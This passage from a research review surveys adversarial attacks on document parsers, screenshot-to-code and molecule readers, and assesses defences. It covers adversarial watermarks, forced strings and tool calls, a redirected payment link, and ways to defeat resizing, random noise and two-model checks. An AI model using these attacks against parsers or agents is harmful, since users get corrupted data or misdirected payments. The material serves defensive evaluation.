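| InternVL, 8 billion parameters | InternVL, 2 billion | 12% | 50% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Qwen, 3 billion | 6% | 17% |
| InternVL, 8 billion | Qwen, 7 billion | 5% | 11% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | InternVL, 8 billion | 9% | 12% |

The watermarks transferred well within two of the three pairs of related models, but poorly between families. Strong transfer doesn't require identical weights, since the two sizes of InternVL have encoders of the same design with different weights. A shared design doesn't guarantee it, as the weak result for the two Qwen models shows. An attacker who wants to disrupt a company's parser therefore still has good reason to find out which model it runs. The test did not include MinerU2.5, either as a target or as a model that watermarks were made for.

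The attacker must also optimise each document separately. That took an average of 17 minutes per page for Qwen2.5-VL and 8 minutes for InternVL2.5.

The attack is disguised as an ordinary watermark. Someone who opens the file sees the word "confidential" across the page, as on many genuine documents. In the readability trial, the 15 volunteers could nearly always read the document. They could also read at least one complete copy of the watermark in 94.8% and 94.3% of ratings for the two adversarial versions, compared with 95.6% for the ordinary one. A person might still find the uneven grey of the adversarial strokes suspicious.

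### Small marks without an optimiser

An attacker may not need gradients to disrupt a layout. In *How Do Document Parsers Break?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) added simulated creases, stamps, thin lines and erased patches to 1,000 pages, in 29 combinations of mark, size and position. They chose these marks in advance to compare their effects, and did not use gradients or search for the worst image. The results therefore provide little evidence about the most damage an attacker could do.

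The two main test systems were PP-StructureV3 and MinerU 2.7.6, which both chain together separate detection and recognition models. In this experiment, MinerU did not use the single vision-language model that Han and colleagues attacked.

Chen and colleagues argue that the area of a mark is a poor guide to the damage. A faint patch across a paragraph may cost a few letters, while a thin line in the wrong place can make the parser skip a line of text and join its neighbours as if nothing were missing. They propose measuring the damage with the block-level structural loss rate. For every block in the parser's clean output, they find the block in the new output whose box overlaps it most. The original block survives if

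IoU ≥ 0.1 and LCS(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|) ≥ 0.5

where a and b are the texts of the two blocks. LCS is the length of the longest sequence of characters that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The loss rate is the share of the original blocks that don't survive.

The overlap threshold is low so that a block that has only moved doesn't count as lost. The text threshold is also lenient, which makes the measure unsuitable for detecting forgery. If an attack changes a block from 1,250.00 to 7,250.00, seven of its eight characters still match, so the measure doesn't count the block as lost.

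The team averaged the loss rate and the character error rate over all pages for each of the 29 combinations. A straight-line fit on the loss rate explained 72.7% of the variation in character error rate on MinerU and 91.6% on PP-StructureV3. A fit on the area of the mark explained only 38.4% and 11.0%, respectively.

A second experiment compared strategies for choosing the marks. On PP-StructureV3, a simple rule that targeted block boundaries and the gaps between blocks caused the same 7.7% loss rate as random choice, but altered 0.5% of the page instead of 3.5%. Nearly all the lost blocks were barely covered by the mark or not covered at all.

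### Do the two measures agree by construction?

The close fit between structural loss and character errors is less impressive than it looks, because both measures compare the same two outputs. Chen and colleagues compute the character error rate against the parser's clean output rather than the true text, and they pair blocks the same way for both measures.

Part of the correlation follows from arithmetic. Turning text a into text b takes at least max(|a|, |b|) − LCS(a, b) edits. If a block fails the text threshold, the LCS is less than half the length of the longer text, so the number of edits is more than half that length and the block's character error rate exceeds 50%. If no new block overlaps the old one, the block counts as lost and its character error rate is 100% by definition. A higher structural loss rate would therefore tend to accompany more character errors in any parser. The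 area of a mark is a property of the input and has no such built-in link to character errors, so the comparison is biased towards the loss rate.

The figures for MinerU are also inconsistent. The loss rate combines blocks with no matching box and blocks whose box matches but whose text doesn't. The first part has an R² of 0.927 with character errors, and the second has 0.893. If both parts rise with character errors, their sum must have an R² of at least 0.893. The reported value is 0.727, so the three figures can't all come from the same averages.

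How well area predicts structural loss depends on the parser. On MinerU, area explained 78% of the variation in the structural loss rate itself, while the share of blocks that a mark touched explained 28%. On PP-StructureV3, area explained 15% and the share of blocks touched explained 85%.

The team's tests of question answering and search are more informative because they don't depend on matching blocks. A language model answered 975 questions using only the parser's text. One set of pages had a small erased patch, and another had a mark of almost the same area aimed at the page structure.

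| Condition | Area altered | Correct answers (MinerU, PP-StructureV3) | Answer missing from the text (MinerU, PP-StructureV3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 63.5%, 63.6% | 0%, 0% |
| Small erased patch | 0.10% | 63.1%, 63.1% | 1.1%, 2.3% |
| Structural mark | 0.11% | 56.2%, 58.1% | 13.7%, 12.2% |
| Large erased patch | 16.61% | 38.8%, 38.4% | 36.8%, 39.6% |

Keyword search also did worse with the structural mark than with the small erased patch. With the mark, the top five results contained the answer for 81% of the questions on MinerU and 83% on PP-StructureV3, compared with 94% and 93% with the patch. Two other language models also gave fewer correct answers with the mark than with the patch.

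The position of a small mark therefore matters a great deal, regardless of the merits of the structural loss rate. But the large patch did the most harm, and the comparison doesn't test whether the loss rate can identify which pages are harmed.

In another experiment, the team ranked the 349 pages with structural marks by loss rate and replaced the parser's output for the worst 35 with the clean output. This recovered 35% of the lost question-answering accuracy on MinerU and 65% on PP-StructureV3, compared with about 10% for 35 pages chosen at random. Ranking by area recovered only about 4%, probably because the marks were all small. In keyword search, ranking by loss rate recovered 32% on PP-StructureV3 but only 14% on MinerU, not much better than random selection.

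These results answer much of the objection for PP-StructureV3 and some of it for MinerU. But the clean output is still the standard, because the team kept only questions whose answers appeared word for word in both parsers' clean text, so the experiments can't detect harm to text the parsers already misread.

Evidence from a vision-language parser is more limited. Chen and colleagues ran PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, an image-to-markup model, on 80 of the pages. The structural mark raised the loss rate by 5.6 percentage points more than the erased patch did (95% interval 2.1 to 10.0), compared with 11.6 points for MinerU and 10.0 for PP-StructureV3 on the same pages. The answer was missing for 2.3 percentage points more of the 221 questions, but the interval for that difference includes zero, so the marks may not have made PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 lose more answers.

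## What is known about models that write code or tool calls from an image?

Some image-to-markup models write code or a similar notation, such as HTML from a screenshot, a plotting script from a chart, SVG (a text format for vector graphics) from a logo, or SMILES (a notation that represents a molecule as a line of characters) from a drawing of a molecule. A wrong token in HTML or a script can change what a program does as well as what a reader sees.

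There seem to be no published adversarial attacks on these four kinds of model. Six queries on arXiv and PubMed, one or two for each kind, returned no test that optimised a perturbation against any of them. The search was short and left out the wider web, so such tests may exist. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers 150 systems, and its list of open challenges includes accessibility and invented components but not adversarial robustness. The closest evidence comes from tests of similar models on damaged images, and from attacks on general vision-language models that output text, coordinates to click or tool calls.

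### Code that runs, looks right or behaves right

The compile rate measures only whether generated code runs, not whether it looks like the input image or works as it should. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a reconstruction objective, under which the rendered output should match the image, from an execution objective, under which the running code should do what the image implies. Code can look like the image without working. In studies they cite, generated pages scored 0.71 to 0.79 for visual similarity to the original, but only 20% to 52% of their interactions worked. These studies involved no attacker, and Zhang and colleagues treat the figures as illustrations from single studies.

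Scores for code and for its rendering also differ on charts. *From Charts to Code* (2025) tested 29 models on 2,186 tasks. On chart-editing tasks, GPT-5.2 averaged 72.21 for its code and 33.41 for the quality of the resulting charts. The two scores measure different things, so the gap isn't simply a loss of accuracy, but a robustness test that scored only the code would miss a lot of visible damage.

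An attack can change where a link leads without changing how the page looks. Suppose a screenshot contains a "Pay now" link, and the correct HTML is `<a href="https://shop.example/pay">Pay now</a>`, but an attacked model writes `<a href="https://shop-pay.example/">Pay now</a>`. The browser draws the same page, so the output gets a perfect score on every metric that compares rendered images, but the customer's payment goes to another site.

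The screenshot doesn't show the link's address, so the model has to take it from the prompt or make it up, and a tester can't check it against the image. The tester can instead click the link to see where it leads, or flag every address that the developer didn't supply. The second check needs no reference page.

Zhang and colleagues describe Vision2Web, a benchmark in which a software agent follows fixed workflows through the generated site, with separate checks for function and appearance. Unrelated functions have separate workflows, so a failed login doesn't prevent the agent from testing functions that don't depend on it. Such a test would find the changed link only if a workflow clicked on it. Another benchmark, Vision2Code, caps the total score when the most heavily weighted category of meaning scores badly, so matching details can't offset a serious error. Formula and table scores such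 as CDM and TEDS have no such cap.

Molecules are easier to judge because standard software can convert every spelling of a SMILES string to one canonical form. Like LaTeX, SMILES allows several spellings, so `CCO` and `OCC` are both ethanol. If the model's output exactly matches the reference after conversion, the model found the right molecule. A syntax check isn't enough, because dropping one letter from `CCO` gives `CO`, which is also valid but represents methanol, a poison.

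Chemists also use Tanimoto similarity, a score that gives partial credit. It divides the number of structural features two molecules share by the number that occur in either. Rajan, Brinkhaus and colleagues (*DECIMER.ai*, 2023) found that their molecule reader's average similarity stayed above 0.95 on all their own test sets, while the share of perfect readings fell as the images got noisier. Partial credit is useful to a curator who will correct the result by hand, but it can hide the substitution of one compound for a similar one.

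### Tests on damaged images

The most direct evidence comes from tests of molecule readers. Rajan and colleagues rotated images by up to 5 degrees either way and sheared them slightly. In *Fine-Tuning DeepSeek-OCR‑2 for Molecular Structure Recognition*, Tang, Dang and Wang (2026) trained DeepSeek-OCR‑2, a successor of the page reader that Sun and colleagues attacked, to write SMILES. They tested the resulting model, MolSeek-OCR, on images with altered appearance and lower quality. The table gives the share of molecules that each reader got exactly right.

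| Reader | Test set | Original images | Damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSRA (hand-written rules) | USPTO | 88% | 7% |
| MolVec (hand-written rules) | USPTO | 88% | 26% |
| MolScribe (neural network) | USPTO | 79% | 75% |
| DECIMER (neural network) | USPTO | 61% | 61% |
| MolSeek-OCR | UOB | 72.6% | 49.7% |
| MolSeek-OCR | Staker | 50.5% | 31.2% |
| MolSeek-OCR | USPTO | 61.0% | 65.6% |
| MolSeek-OCR | CLEF | 63.3% | 70.7% |

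A rotation that a chemist would hardly notice nearly disabled OSRA. Rajan and colleagues cite an earlier suggestion that the rule-based programs were tuned too closely to the standard benchmarks. DECIMER was trained on a wide variety of distorted images, so its steady score shows that it can handle the kinds of distortion included in its training. Newer programs are more accurate, and *AdaptMol* reports exact readings for 82.5% to 94.2% of the molecules on four sets of rotated and sheared images.

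MolSeek-OCR unexpectedly did better on two damaged sets than on the originals. In the same tests, DECIMER and MolScribe also did better on the damaged CLEF images. The two versions of CLEF probably differ in some way that makes the damaged one easier for neural networks, so damage may not be the only cause of the drops on the other sets.

In *Pattern over Pixels*, Nguyen, Chaparro and Mastropaolo (2026) tested whether five commercial models could infer an element's size from a screenshot. They took 30 web pages with repeated elements, such as a column of equal cards, and made one element 10% or 20% wider or narrower. Each model received the screenshot and the HTML with that element's width blanked out, and had to fill in the value. In a second version, they changed the font size of a piece of text instead.

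Even on undamaged screenshots, the models gave the correct width only 21% of the time on average. In 70% of cases they answered 100%, the width of all the other cards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated one card at about 118%, rounded this to 120%, and then answered 100% to match the pattern. Accuracy for font sizes was 8%.

Nguyen and colleagues then covered less than 2% of each screenshot with eight small opaque rectangles. The share of answers that followed the pattern rose from 69.8% to 73.9% for cards and from 80.2% to 82.1% for text. One model's share rose by 9.4 percentage points on cards and another's fell by 1.7. Each model was run on each screenshot only once, so the smaller differences can't be distinguished from noise.

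The size and position of the altered card mattered more. The models followed the pattern 51% of the time when the card was 20% narrower and 82% when it was 10% wider. They did so 62% of the time for a card in the middle of the column and 74% for one at either end. These results may not carry over to whole-page generation, where a model has only its own earlier output to copy, because the HTML given to the models here already contained the wrong answer many times.

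The chart experiments tested how well models interpret charts, not whether they can write code to reproduce them. *CHAOS* (2025) reports that distortions people could often barely see reduced performance by at least 4%, and that the performance of chart-specialised models fell by 23% on average at this mildest level. In *Losing the Plot* (2025), models often identified blur and requested a cleaner image. With noise or JPEG compression, they seldom mentioned the quality and often answered even when a person couldn't have read the chart. A plotting script written from such a chart could contain invented numbers and still run.

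Work on images of source code suggests that how well a model understands code in an image is a poor guide to how accurately it can transcribe it. *Seeing is Coding* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 79.5% of questions correctly from code images compressed eightfold, compared with 74.8% from the plain text. But when models had to reproduce the code, wrong tokens appeared at up to twofold compression, wrong lines at twofold to fourfold, and wrong blocks beyond that. For SVG, *WildSVG* (2026) introduces the task of extracting logos and icons from real photographs, where the shadows, obstructions and slanted views are natural rather than chosen by an attacker.

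### Why average damage doesn't limit the worst case

A noise test estimates an average, while an attacker looks for a maximum. If the noise stays within the budget ε, then

average of ℓ( f(x + δ), y ) ≤ max ℓ( f(x + δ), y ), with the maximum over all δ of size at most ε

where f(x + δ) is the model's output and ℓ the task loss, as before. The inequality gives a floor for the worst case and no ceiling. If one perturbation in a million is harmful, 1,440 random tries have only about a 0.14% chance of finding one. An attacker with gradients doesn't have to wait for luck.

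Optimised changes to an image can do far more harm than random noise of the same strength, partly because images have so many pixels. In the linear model that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain adversarial examples, the effect of an attack grows with the number of pixel values, while the effect of random noise typically grows only with its square root. A colour screenshot of 1,000 by 1,400 pixels has 4.2 million values, so the attack's effect would be about 2,000 times as large. Real networks aren't linear, so the ratio shouldn't be taken literally, but it helps explain why Han and colleagues' optimised watermarks did so much more harm than equally strong noise.

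Damage can also improve the average result, as it seemed to for MolSeek-OCR on two sets. The worst case can never be better than the clean result, because the attacker can leave the image alone. Surviving rotation or blur also doesn't show that a model would survive a much smaller change chosen by an attacker. Rotating a line drawing, for example, turns some white pixels black, which is far outside a budget of 8/255.

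Tests with common corruptions, such as blur and noise, and tests with deliberate attacks can rank models in opposite orders. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) compared image encoders for captioning. The ordinary CLIP encoder did best under common corruptions, while two versions trained to resist attacks lost over half their score on several corruptions. Under strong attacks, the model with the ordinary encoder had no meaningful robustness. A developer who chose a screenshot reader by its results on noisy images could therefore pick the one easiest to attack.

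### Forced strings, clicks and tool calls

Studies of general vision-language models provide better evidence about what an attacker can make a model write. *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) optimised images that made a model produce chosen output, leak the text of its conversation, override its safety training or accept a false statement. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) report that these attacks succeeded at least 80% of the time on LLaVA, and that Schlarmann and Hein (2023) made captions direct readers to chosen web addresses with a perturbation budget as small as 1/255. Xiaohan Fu and colleagues (2023) used perturbed images to make models produce tool calls with exact syntax, and Lukas Aichberger and colleagues (2025) attacked agents that operate a computer from screenshots.

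A tool call needs exact syntax, although a service that constrains its output with a grammar would also ensure valid syntax for the attacker. Click coordinates can be less exact. *MissClick* (2026) attacks models that read a screenshot and write the coordinates of the next click. The untargeted version succeeds if the click lands outside the correct region, and the targeted version succeeds if it lands inside a region the attacker chose. A 100-by-40-pixel button contains 4,000 points, so thousands of different outputs can have the same effect, but an exact-match score would count nearly all of them as failures.

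*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) studies an attacker who controls one image on a web page and wants the agent to select it and carry out the matching action in the browser. The attack targets the agent's complete response and has to work despite other images on the page and changes in position. A screenshot-to-HTML model is in a similar situation because it also reads a page whose parts come from different people. However, its output can be much longer, since a browser action takes a few tokens and a web page can take thousands.

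### Disrupting an output and inserting content

A high success rate may mean only that the attack changed the output. Liu and Lao therefore measured separately whether an attack disturbed a model's answer and whether the answer contained what the attacker wanted. They made perturbations targeting seven phrases, such as "visit www.example.com", and added them to three photographs and four images with text (a bill, a web page, a chat and a screen of code), changing each pixel value by at most 16 grey levels. Four small open models answered 15 harmless questions about the images, which gave 6,615 pairs of clean and attacked answers.

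A language model judged each pair and counted an insertion as strong if the answer contained the phrase or a variant of the same kind, such as "account number" for "card number". The broad count also includes answers that shared only the phrase's theme. BLIP-2, one of the four models, never changed its answers and supplied a third of the pairs, so the table also gives the results without it.

| Outcome | All pairs | Without BLIP-2 |
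|---|---|---|
| Wording clearly changed | 66.4% | 99.5% |
| Judge found a substantial change | 46.6% | 70% |
| Broad insertion | 0.76% (50 pairs) | 1.1% |
| Strong insertion | 0.29% (19 pairs) | 0.43% |
| The phrase itself, or nearly | 0.03% (2 pairs) | 0.05% |

Liu and Lao describe the gap between disruption and insertion as roughly ninetyfold, but that figure measures changes in wording, which can include harmless paraphrases. On the judge's stricter measure, the gap is still about sixtyfold. They report no control with random noise, so the optimisation may not have caused all of the disruption. The labels they used to check the judge came from another language model, although the paper sometimes calls it a human labeller.

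The low insertion rates are compatible with the high rates for *Image Hijacks* because the attacks differ. Liu and Lao optimised a separate picture on the open models and used a ready-made network to turn it into noise for any photograph, rather than optimising the noise directly on the image that the model would see. They suspect that this conversion loses the exact words and keeps only a general theme. An attacker who can compute gradients for one particular page doesn't need the conversion, so these results are weak evidence of how well a direct attack on a code-writing model would work.

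The conversion could also explain BLIP-2's immunity. Liu and Lao suggest that BLIP-2 may filter out small perturbations by compressing each image into 32 vectors. But Gao and colleagues greatly lengthened BLIP-2's captions by attacking it directly, so this design does not protect against all attacks.

In Liu and Lao's broad counts, insertions were about as common on photographs as on images with text. The four images with text had 29 insertions in 3,780 pairs (0.77%), and the three photographs had 21 in 2,835 (0.74%). The chat screenshot had none. These counts don't support Liu and Lao's conclusion that insertions cluster on screenshots and documents, where a web address or an account number fits in naturally. The strongest insertions support it better, since both near-exact ones occurred on a screenshot.

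That screenshot showed a Python file in a code editor, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B's task was to extract all the text. On the clean image, the model transcribed the import statements at the top of the file. On the attacked image, it described a web browser with several open tabs and wrote `http://www.example.com`. This is the closest any of these experiments came to an attack on code transcription. The result recurred with noise made from a larger group of models, so the two near-exact insertions are probably the same case counted twice.

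The address is weak evidence of control because it is a standard placeholder, which a model that mistakes a code editor for a browser might write without prompting from an attacker. Counting how often the noise made for the other six phrases also produced the address would show whether this happened. Liu and Lao also uploaded the attacked screenshot to GPT-4o, which noted the distortion, read the import statements correctly and left out the address. They tried this once and kept no transcript.

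## Which defences reduce the damage?

A developer can train a model to resist perturbations, process each image before passing it to the model, or check the output afterwards. The evidence is strongest for training, but the experiments used models that caption photographs or answer questions about them. A single search found no published tests of adversarial training on models that transcribe pages, though some may exist.

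### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training adds an attack to every training step. With N training images xᵢ and their correct markup yᵢ, the developer looks for weights θ that solve

min (1/N) Σᵢ max L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ), with the maximum over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

For the running formula, the inner step searches for the perturbation that makes `\frac{a-b}{2}` least probable. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the model still outputs this string. Developers can't compute the inner maximum exactly, so they approximate it with a few steps of PGD. With three steps, each example needs four forward and backward passes instead of one. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) say in *Double Visual Defense* that adversarial training often adds five to ten times the compute.

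For a model that generates text, L is the usual teacher-forced loss. A higher loss doesn't always mean a worse output, so some of the training may go into resisting harmless perturbations.

A cheaper method hardens only the vision encoder. FARE, the hardened version of CLIP that Mei and colleagues used to build their strongest transfer attacks, starts from a finished encoder f₀ and trains a copy f to solve

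min Σᵢ max ‖f(xᵢ + δ) − f₀(xᵢ)‖²

The copy of the encoder learns to give an attacked image nearly the same features as the original encoder gives the clean one. This training needs no captions or markup, and the language model doesn't need retraining because the features are close to those it was trained on.

Concentrating on the encoder makes sense, since a larger language model doesn't seem to compensate for a weak encoder. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024) attacked two sizes of LLaVA at 8/255. The caption score was 12.5 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 7.0 for the 13-billion-parameter model. Their accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, was 8% and 10% respectively.

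Wang and colleagues hardened more of the model. They trained a CLIP encoder from scratch on attacked images from a web-scale collection, which took about a week on a large cluster of Google TPUs. They then attached the encoder to LLaVA and used attacked images again while teaching the model to follow instructions. The table gives their CIDEr scores for captions and their accuracy on TextVQA.

| Model | Captions: clean | Captions: 8/255 | TextVQA: clean | TextVQA: 4/255 | TextVQA: 8/255 |
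|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 121.7 | 2.6 | 37.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 106.8 | 30.4 | 26.2% | 10.2% | 4.2% |
| New encoder | 120.1 | 76.4 | 42.7% | 29.8% | 17.7% |
| New encoder, tuned at 4/255 | 116.6 | 79.8 | 43.3% | 31.1% | 19.4% |
| New encoder, tuned at 8/255 | 108.6 | 81.3 | 38.2% | 32.4% | 22.5% |

The new encoder also appears to read clean images better, but the comparison is uneven because the new encoder is larger and the ordinary one apparently received smaller images. In a separate test with both at 336 by 336 pixels, clean TextVQA accuracy was 46.1% for the ordinary encoder, 45.1% for the new one, and 38.9% for the version tuned at 8/255.

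Wang and colleagues also tried to make the models output six chosen strings, including a web address and a call to an email tool, using ten photographs for each string. At a budget of 4/255, the attack succeeded every time on the ordinary model and never on the hardened ones. At 16/255, it succeeded 65% of the time on the FARE model and 3.3% of the time (2 of 60 attempts) on the version tuned at 8/255. A failed attack can still spoil the output. When the target was the email call, the version tuned at 8/255 never produced it, but its caption score fell from 114 at a budget of 4/255 to 42 at 16/255.

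Adversarial training works better when the model's encoder has already been hardened. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) applied it to a LLaVA model with an ordinary encoder. The model's average clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and strong attacks still reduced the score to zero. Wang and colleagues' model collapsed completely under the same approach. With an encoder already hardened on web-scale data, adversarial training raised average question-answering accuracy under attack at 8/255 from 25.9% to 30.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 51.9% to 49.4%.

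### Would this work for pages?

Hardening an image encoder lowers clean performance more on tasks that involve reading. In Malik and colleagues' tests, FARE lowered the clean caption score on the COCO photographs by 10% and clean TextVQA accuracy by 28%. Their best encoder of the same size lowered the same scores by 1% and 9%. Reading probably suffers more because an encoder trained to ignore small changes also ignores some fine strokes, which matter much more for telling a comma from a full stop than for recognising a dog.

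TextVQA is still much easier than transcription, because the answers are short and the text is often large. These encoders also take images of only 336 by 336 pixels. A page with 50 lines of text would have fewer than seven pixels per line, including the space between lines, so a model that transcribes whole pages would need a hardened encoder trained at a much higher resolution.

Developers of page readers already train on damaged pages. For WeVisDoc, Yu and colleagues generated degraded versions of pages and checked that the text was still readable and matched its markup. A second round of training, aimed at the model's remaining errors, raised the larger model's score by 4.03 points on real degraded pages. This kind of training averages over ordinary damage instead of searching for the worst-case perturbation, so the gain doesn't show how the model would respond to an optimised perturbation.

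*ArmorOCR* (2026) addresses a problem closer to an attack on text recognition. It trains a model on text that people can make out from its visual context but that models overlook or misread. It reports consistent improvements on such text and competitive performance on general text recognition. Resistance to odd or camouflaged lettering doesn't imply resistance to faint noise over a normal invoice, or vice versa.

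### Processing the image first

Altering the input image takes far fewer resources than changing the model. JPEG compression rounds away fine patterns, blur averages neighbouring pixels, and resizing shifts a perturbation relative to the pixel grid on which the attacker optimised it. A service can also add random noise so that the attacker can't know exactly what input the model will receive.

All of these defences also remove detail from documents that nobody has tampered with. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) tested 18 models on 812 samples with ordinary visual damage and found charts and tables much more fragile than document-like inputs. Blurring every page would therefore probably do the most harm to tables, where a wrong digit can have serious consequences.

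Han and colleagues tested resizing as a defence against their adversarial watermarks on two models that answer questions about documents. They limited the longest side of each page and tested both watermarks optimised at one size and watermarks optimised for several sizes at once. The table gives success rates on 96 pages with 403 questions.

| Model | Longest side | Ordinary watermark | Optimised at one size | Optimised at several sizes |
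|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | original | 4.2% | 97.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1,280 pixels | 9.1% | 16.6% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1,920 pixels | 7.7% | 25.3% | 40.9% |
| InternVL2.5 | original | 9.4% | 72.0% | 69.3% |
| InternVL2.5 | 1,280 pixels | 10.8% | 48.9% | 63.9% |
| InternVL2.5 | 1,920 pixels | 10.5% | 67.4% | 67.7% |

On Qwen2.5-VL, resizing seems to work very well against an attack optimised for one image size, but much less well against one optimised for several. At 1,280 pixels, an ordinary watermark would account for about half of the single-size attack's successes, but the attack for several sizes roughly doubles the success rate, to 41%. An attacker who knew the exact limit could probably exceed that by optimising for that size alone. Resizing helped much less on InternVL2.5. That model already cuts every page into at most 12 tiles of 448 by 448 pixels, so a size limit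 may change its input less.

Sun and colleagues included JPEG compression in every query of their failed string-only attack on DeepSeek-OCR. They did not run the attack without it, so whether compression protected the model is unknown. They leave adversarial training, random processing and output consistency checks to future work.

### How an attacker adapts

Suppose a defence applies a processing step g to each input x before passing it to the model f. The service then runs f(g(x)), so its robustness depends on the worst perturbation for g and f combined. A test that builds a perturbation against f alone and then applies g measures only whether attacks on f transfer to the combined system. The defence can do well on this test even if equally small perturbations would defeat the combined system.

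If g is fixed, the attacker includes it in the optimisation. Some steps have no useful gradient. For example, rounding, which turns a pixel value of 130.4 into 130, has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. The attacker uses the rounded value to compute the model's output, but treats the derivative of rounding as 1 when computing the gradient. For a more complicated step, a smooth approximation can supply the gradient.

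Han and colleagues used a watermark to attack the image-to-markup model MinerU2.5, which resizes images before layout analysis. To get past the resizing, they used the software's real output in the forward pass and the gradient of a similar differentiable resizing in the backward pass. The finished watermark still ruined the unmodified parser's output. Resizing does not protect a model if the attacker knows about it and can approximate it.

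If g is random, the attacker optimises the average result, a method called expectation over transformation. An untargeted attacker draws K random versions g₁, …, g_K of the processing and solves

max (1/K) Σₖ L(θ, gₖ(x + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

If a service shifts each formula image by zero to three pixels at random, a perturbation that turns the minus into a plus at only one of the four positions will fail three times out of four. An attacker can instead optimise the average over K random shifts at each step, which favours perturbations that work at all four positions. This makes the attack harder, because each step takes K times as much computation and the perturbation may have to be larger.

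Malik and colleagues tested random noise as a defence on LLaVA with an ordinary encoder. Noise restored caption and question-answering scores from near zero to about the level of hardened models, with little loss on clean images, and it still helped a lot when the attacker averaged over noisy copies. Their measurements suggest that it works because noise moved the features of attacked images further than those of clean images, and back towards the clean version. The average cosine similarity between the attacked and clean features rose from 0.53 to 0.71.

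The team acknowledges that these gains do not extend to fully white-box adaptive attackers, and presents noise as a practical defence when the attacker doesn't know what happens to the image before the model reads it. That assumption is risky for a popular open page reader whose software anyone can inspect. Nor do the tests show what the same noise would do to a decimal point a few pixels wide. (Randomised smoothing also uses noise, but combines the outputs for many noisy copies to obtain a mathematical guarantee.)

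A defence can also look effective because it was tested against a weak attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that telling the model an image might be perturbed improved its captions substantially, though putting a random string before the prompt worked about as well. When Malik and colleagues repeated the test with a stronger series of attacks, the benefit on ordinary models nearly disappeared. Switching to the stronger attacks also cut the FARE model's average caption score at 8/255 from 39.0 to 13.0.

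### Rendering the output and comparing it

Unlike a caption, markup can be rendered, so the service can compare the rendered output with the image it received. Suppose an attacked picture of `\frac{a-b}{2}` makes the model write `\frac{a+b}{2}`. A grammar check would accept this string, but the rendered picture has a plus where the input has a minus.

A simple pixel comparison misses the difference. In the 256-by-64 image used earlier, the vertical stroke of the plus covers about 16 of 16,384 pixels, which adds 0.001 to the average difference on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The attacker's haze of 8 grey levels can add up to 0.031, so this harmless change can be about 30 times as large as the evidence of the error.

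The service can remove most of the haze by making pixels black if they are darker than mid-grey and white otherwise. A change of 8 levels can't move white paper across that threshold. The stroke remains, as do changes that push edge pixels already close to mid-grey across the threshold. The service should then judge the image by its worst small window instead of an average over the whole image, because one wrong digit on a full page may change only a few pixels in a hundred thousand.

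Aligning the two pictures is harder, because a check with the 5-pixel tolerance that Deng and colleagues needed for shifts in LaTeX rendering could miss a stroke two pixels wide. CDM avoids this problem, but it needs the source of both formulas. At run time the service has only one, so it would need a separate detector to find the symbols in the other picture.

Comparing the rendered output with the input image suits formulas typeset in a known font. This check correctly accepts `{a-b \over 2}` in place of `\frac{a-b}{2}`, since both render the same picture, and it would catch a missing denominator or a formula repeated 30 times. On a scanned invoice, the font, spacing and line breaks of the rendered Markdown would differ from the original almost everywhere, and a legitimate watermark would be missing. The check also can't verify link targets, hidden form fields or scripts, which don't appear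 in the rendered image, or tool calls, which aren't rendered.

A neural network trained to judge whether two pictures show the same content could tolerate differences in style, but it would give the attacker another target. Let C be a score that is low when the network judges two pictures to match. For a chosen output t, the attacker solves

min L(θ, x + δ, t) + μ · C(x + δ, compile(t))

where μ sets the balance between the two terms. The attacker doesn't need a gradient through the LaTeX compiler, because t is fixed and compile(t) is a picture the attacker can make in advance. Simple rules such as thresholding are cruder but leave the attacker less room, since within a small budget a solid minus sign can't be made to look like a plus.

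Developers already use rendering for other purposes. Deng and colleagues used it to score their model, and Yu and colleagues generate synthetic pages from known markup as training examples with exact answers. These uses don't test the rendering check under attack, and neither Han and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues tried it against their attacks.

### Asking a second reader

A service can also transcribe each page with two models and send disagreements to a person. An attacker can then avoid review only by making both models produce the same wrong value. Disrupting both usually isn't enough, because they would probably make different mistakes.

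If a service compares the outputs of two models, the models should be unrelated, because Han and colleagues' watermarks transferred well within some model families but poorly between them. Their transfer rates count any wrong answer, so two models would have given the same wrong answer less often than those rates. It is hard to tell from product names whether two models are related. MinerU2.5's encoder comes from Qwen2-VL, and WeVisDoc starts from Qwen3-VL, so a service that used both might be comparing related models.

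The models that read the image must also work separately. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested models that merge the features of two encoders, and perturbed only the image given to one encoder. In the model that combined DINOv2 and SigLIP, this cut the caption score from 125.9 to 25.2, although SigLIP received the clean photograph. The second encoder added useful information on clean images but could not make up for the perturbed input to the first.

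An attacker who knows both models can optimise against them together:

min L₁(x + δ, t) + L₂(x + δ, t)

where L₁ and L₂ are the two models' losses. This should be harder than attacking one model, though nobody in the document experiments described here measured how much harder. Keeping the choice of the second model secret would help only as long as the attacker couldn't guess it.

The main drawback of comparing two models' outputs is false alarms. On clean pages in Han and colleagues' transfer test, the two sizes of InternVL were both correct on 741 of 894 questions, and the two sizes of Qwen were both correct on 815. At least one model therefore failed on 17% of the questions for InternVL and 9% for Qwen, and many of those failures would have caused a disagreement without any attacker. On a full page of several thousand characters, two models will nearly always differ somewhere. The check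 is more practical for a few important fields, such as the total and the account number, once both models' answers are converted to the same format.

The next table compares the defences.

| Defence | Cost | Failures it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
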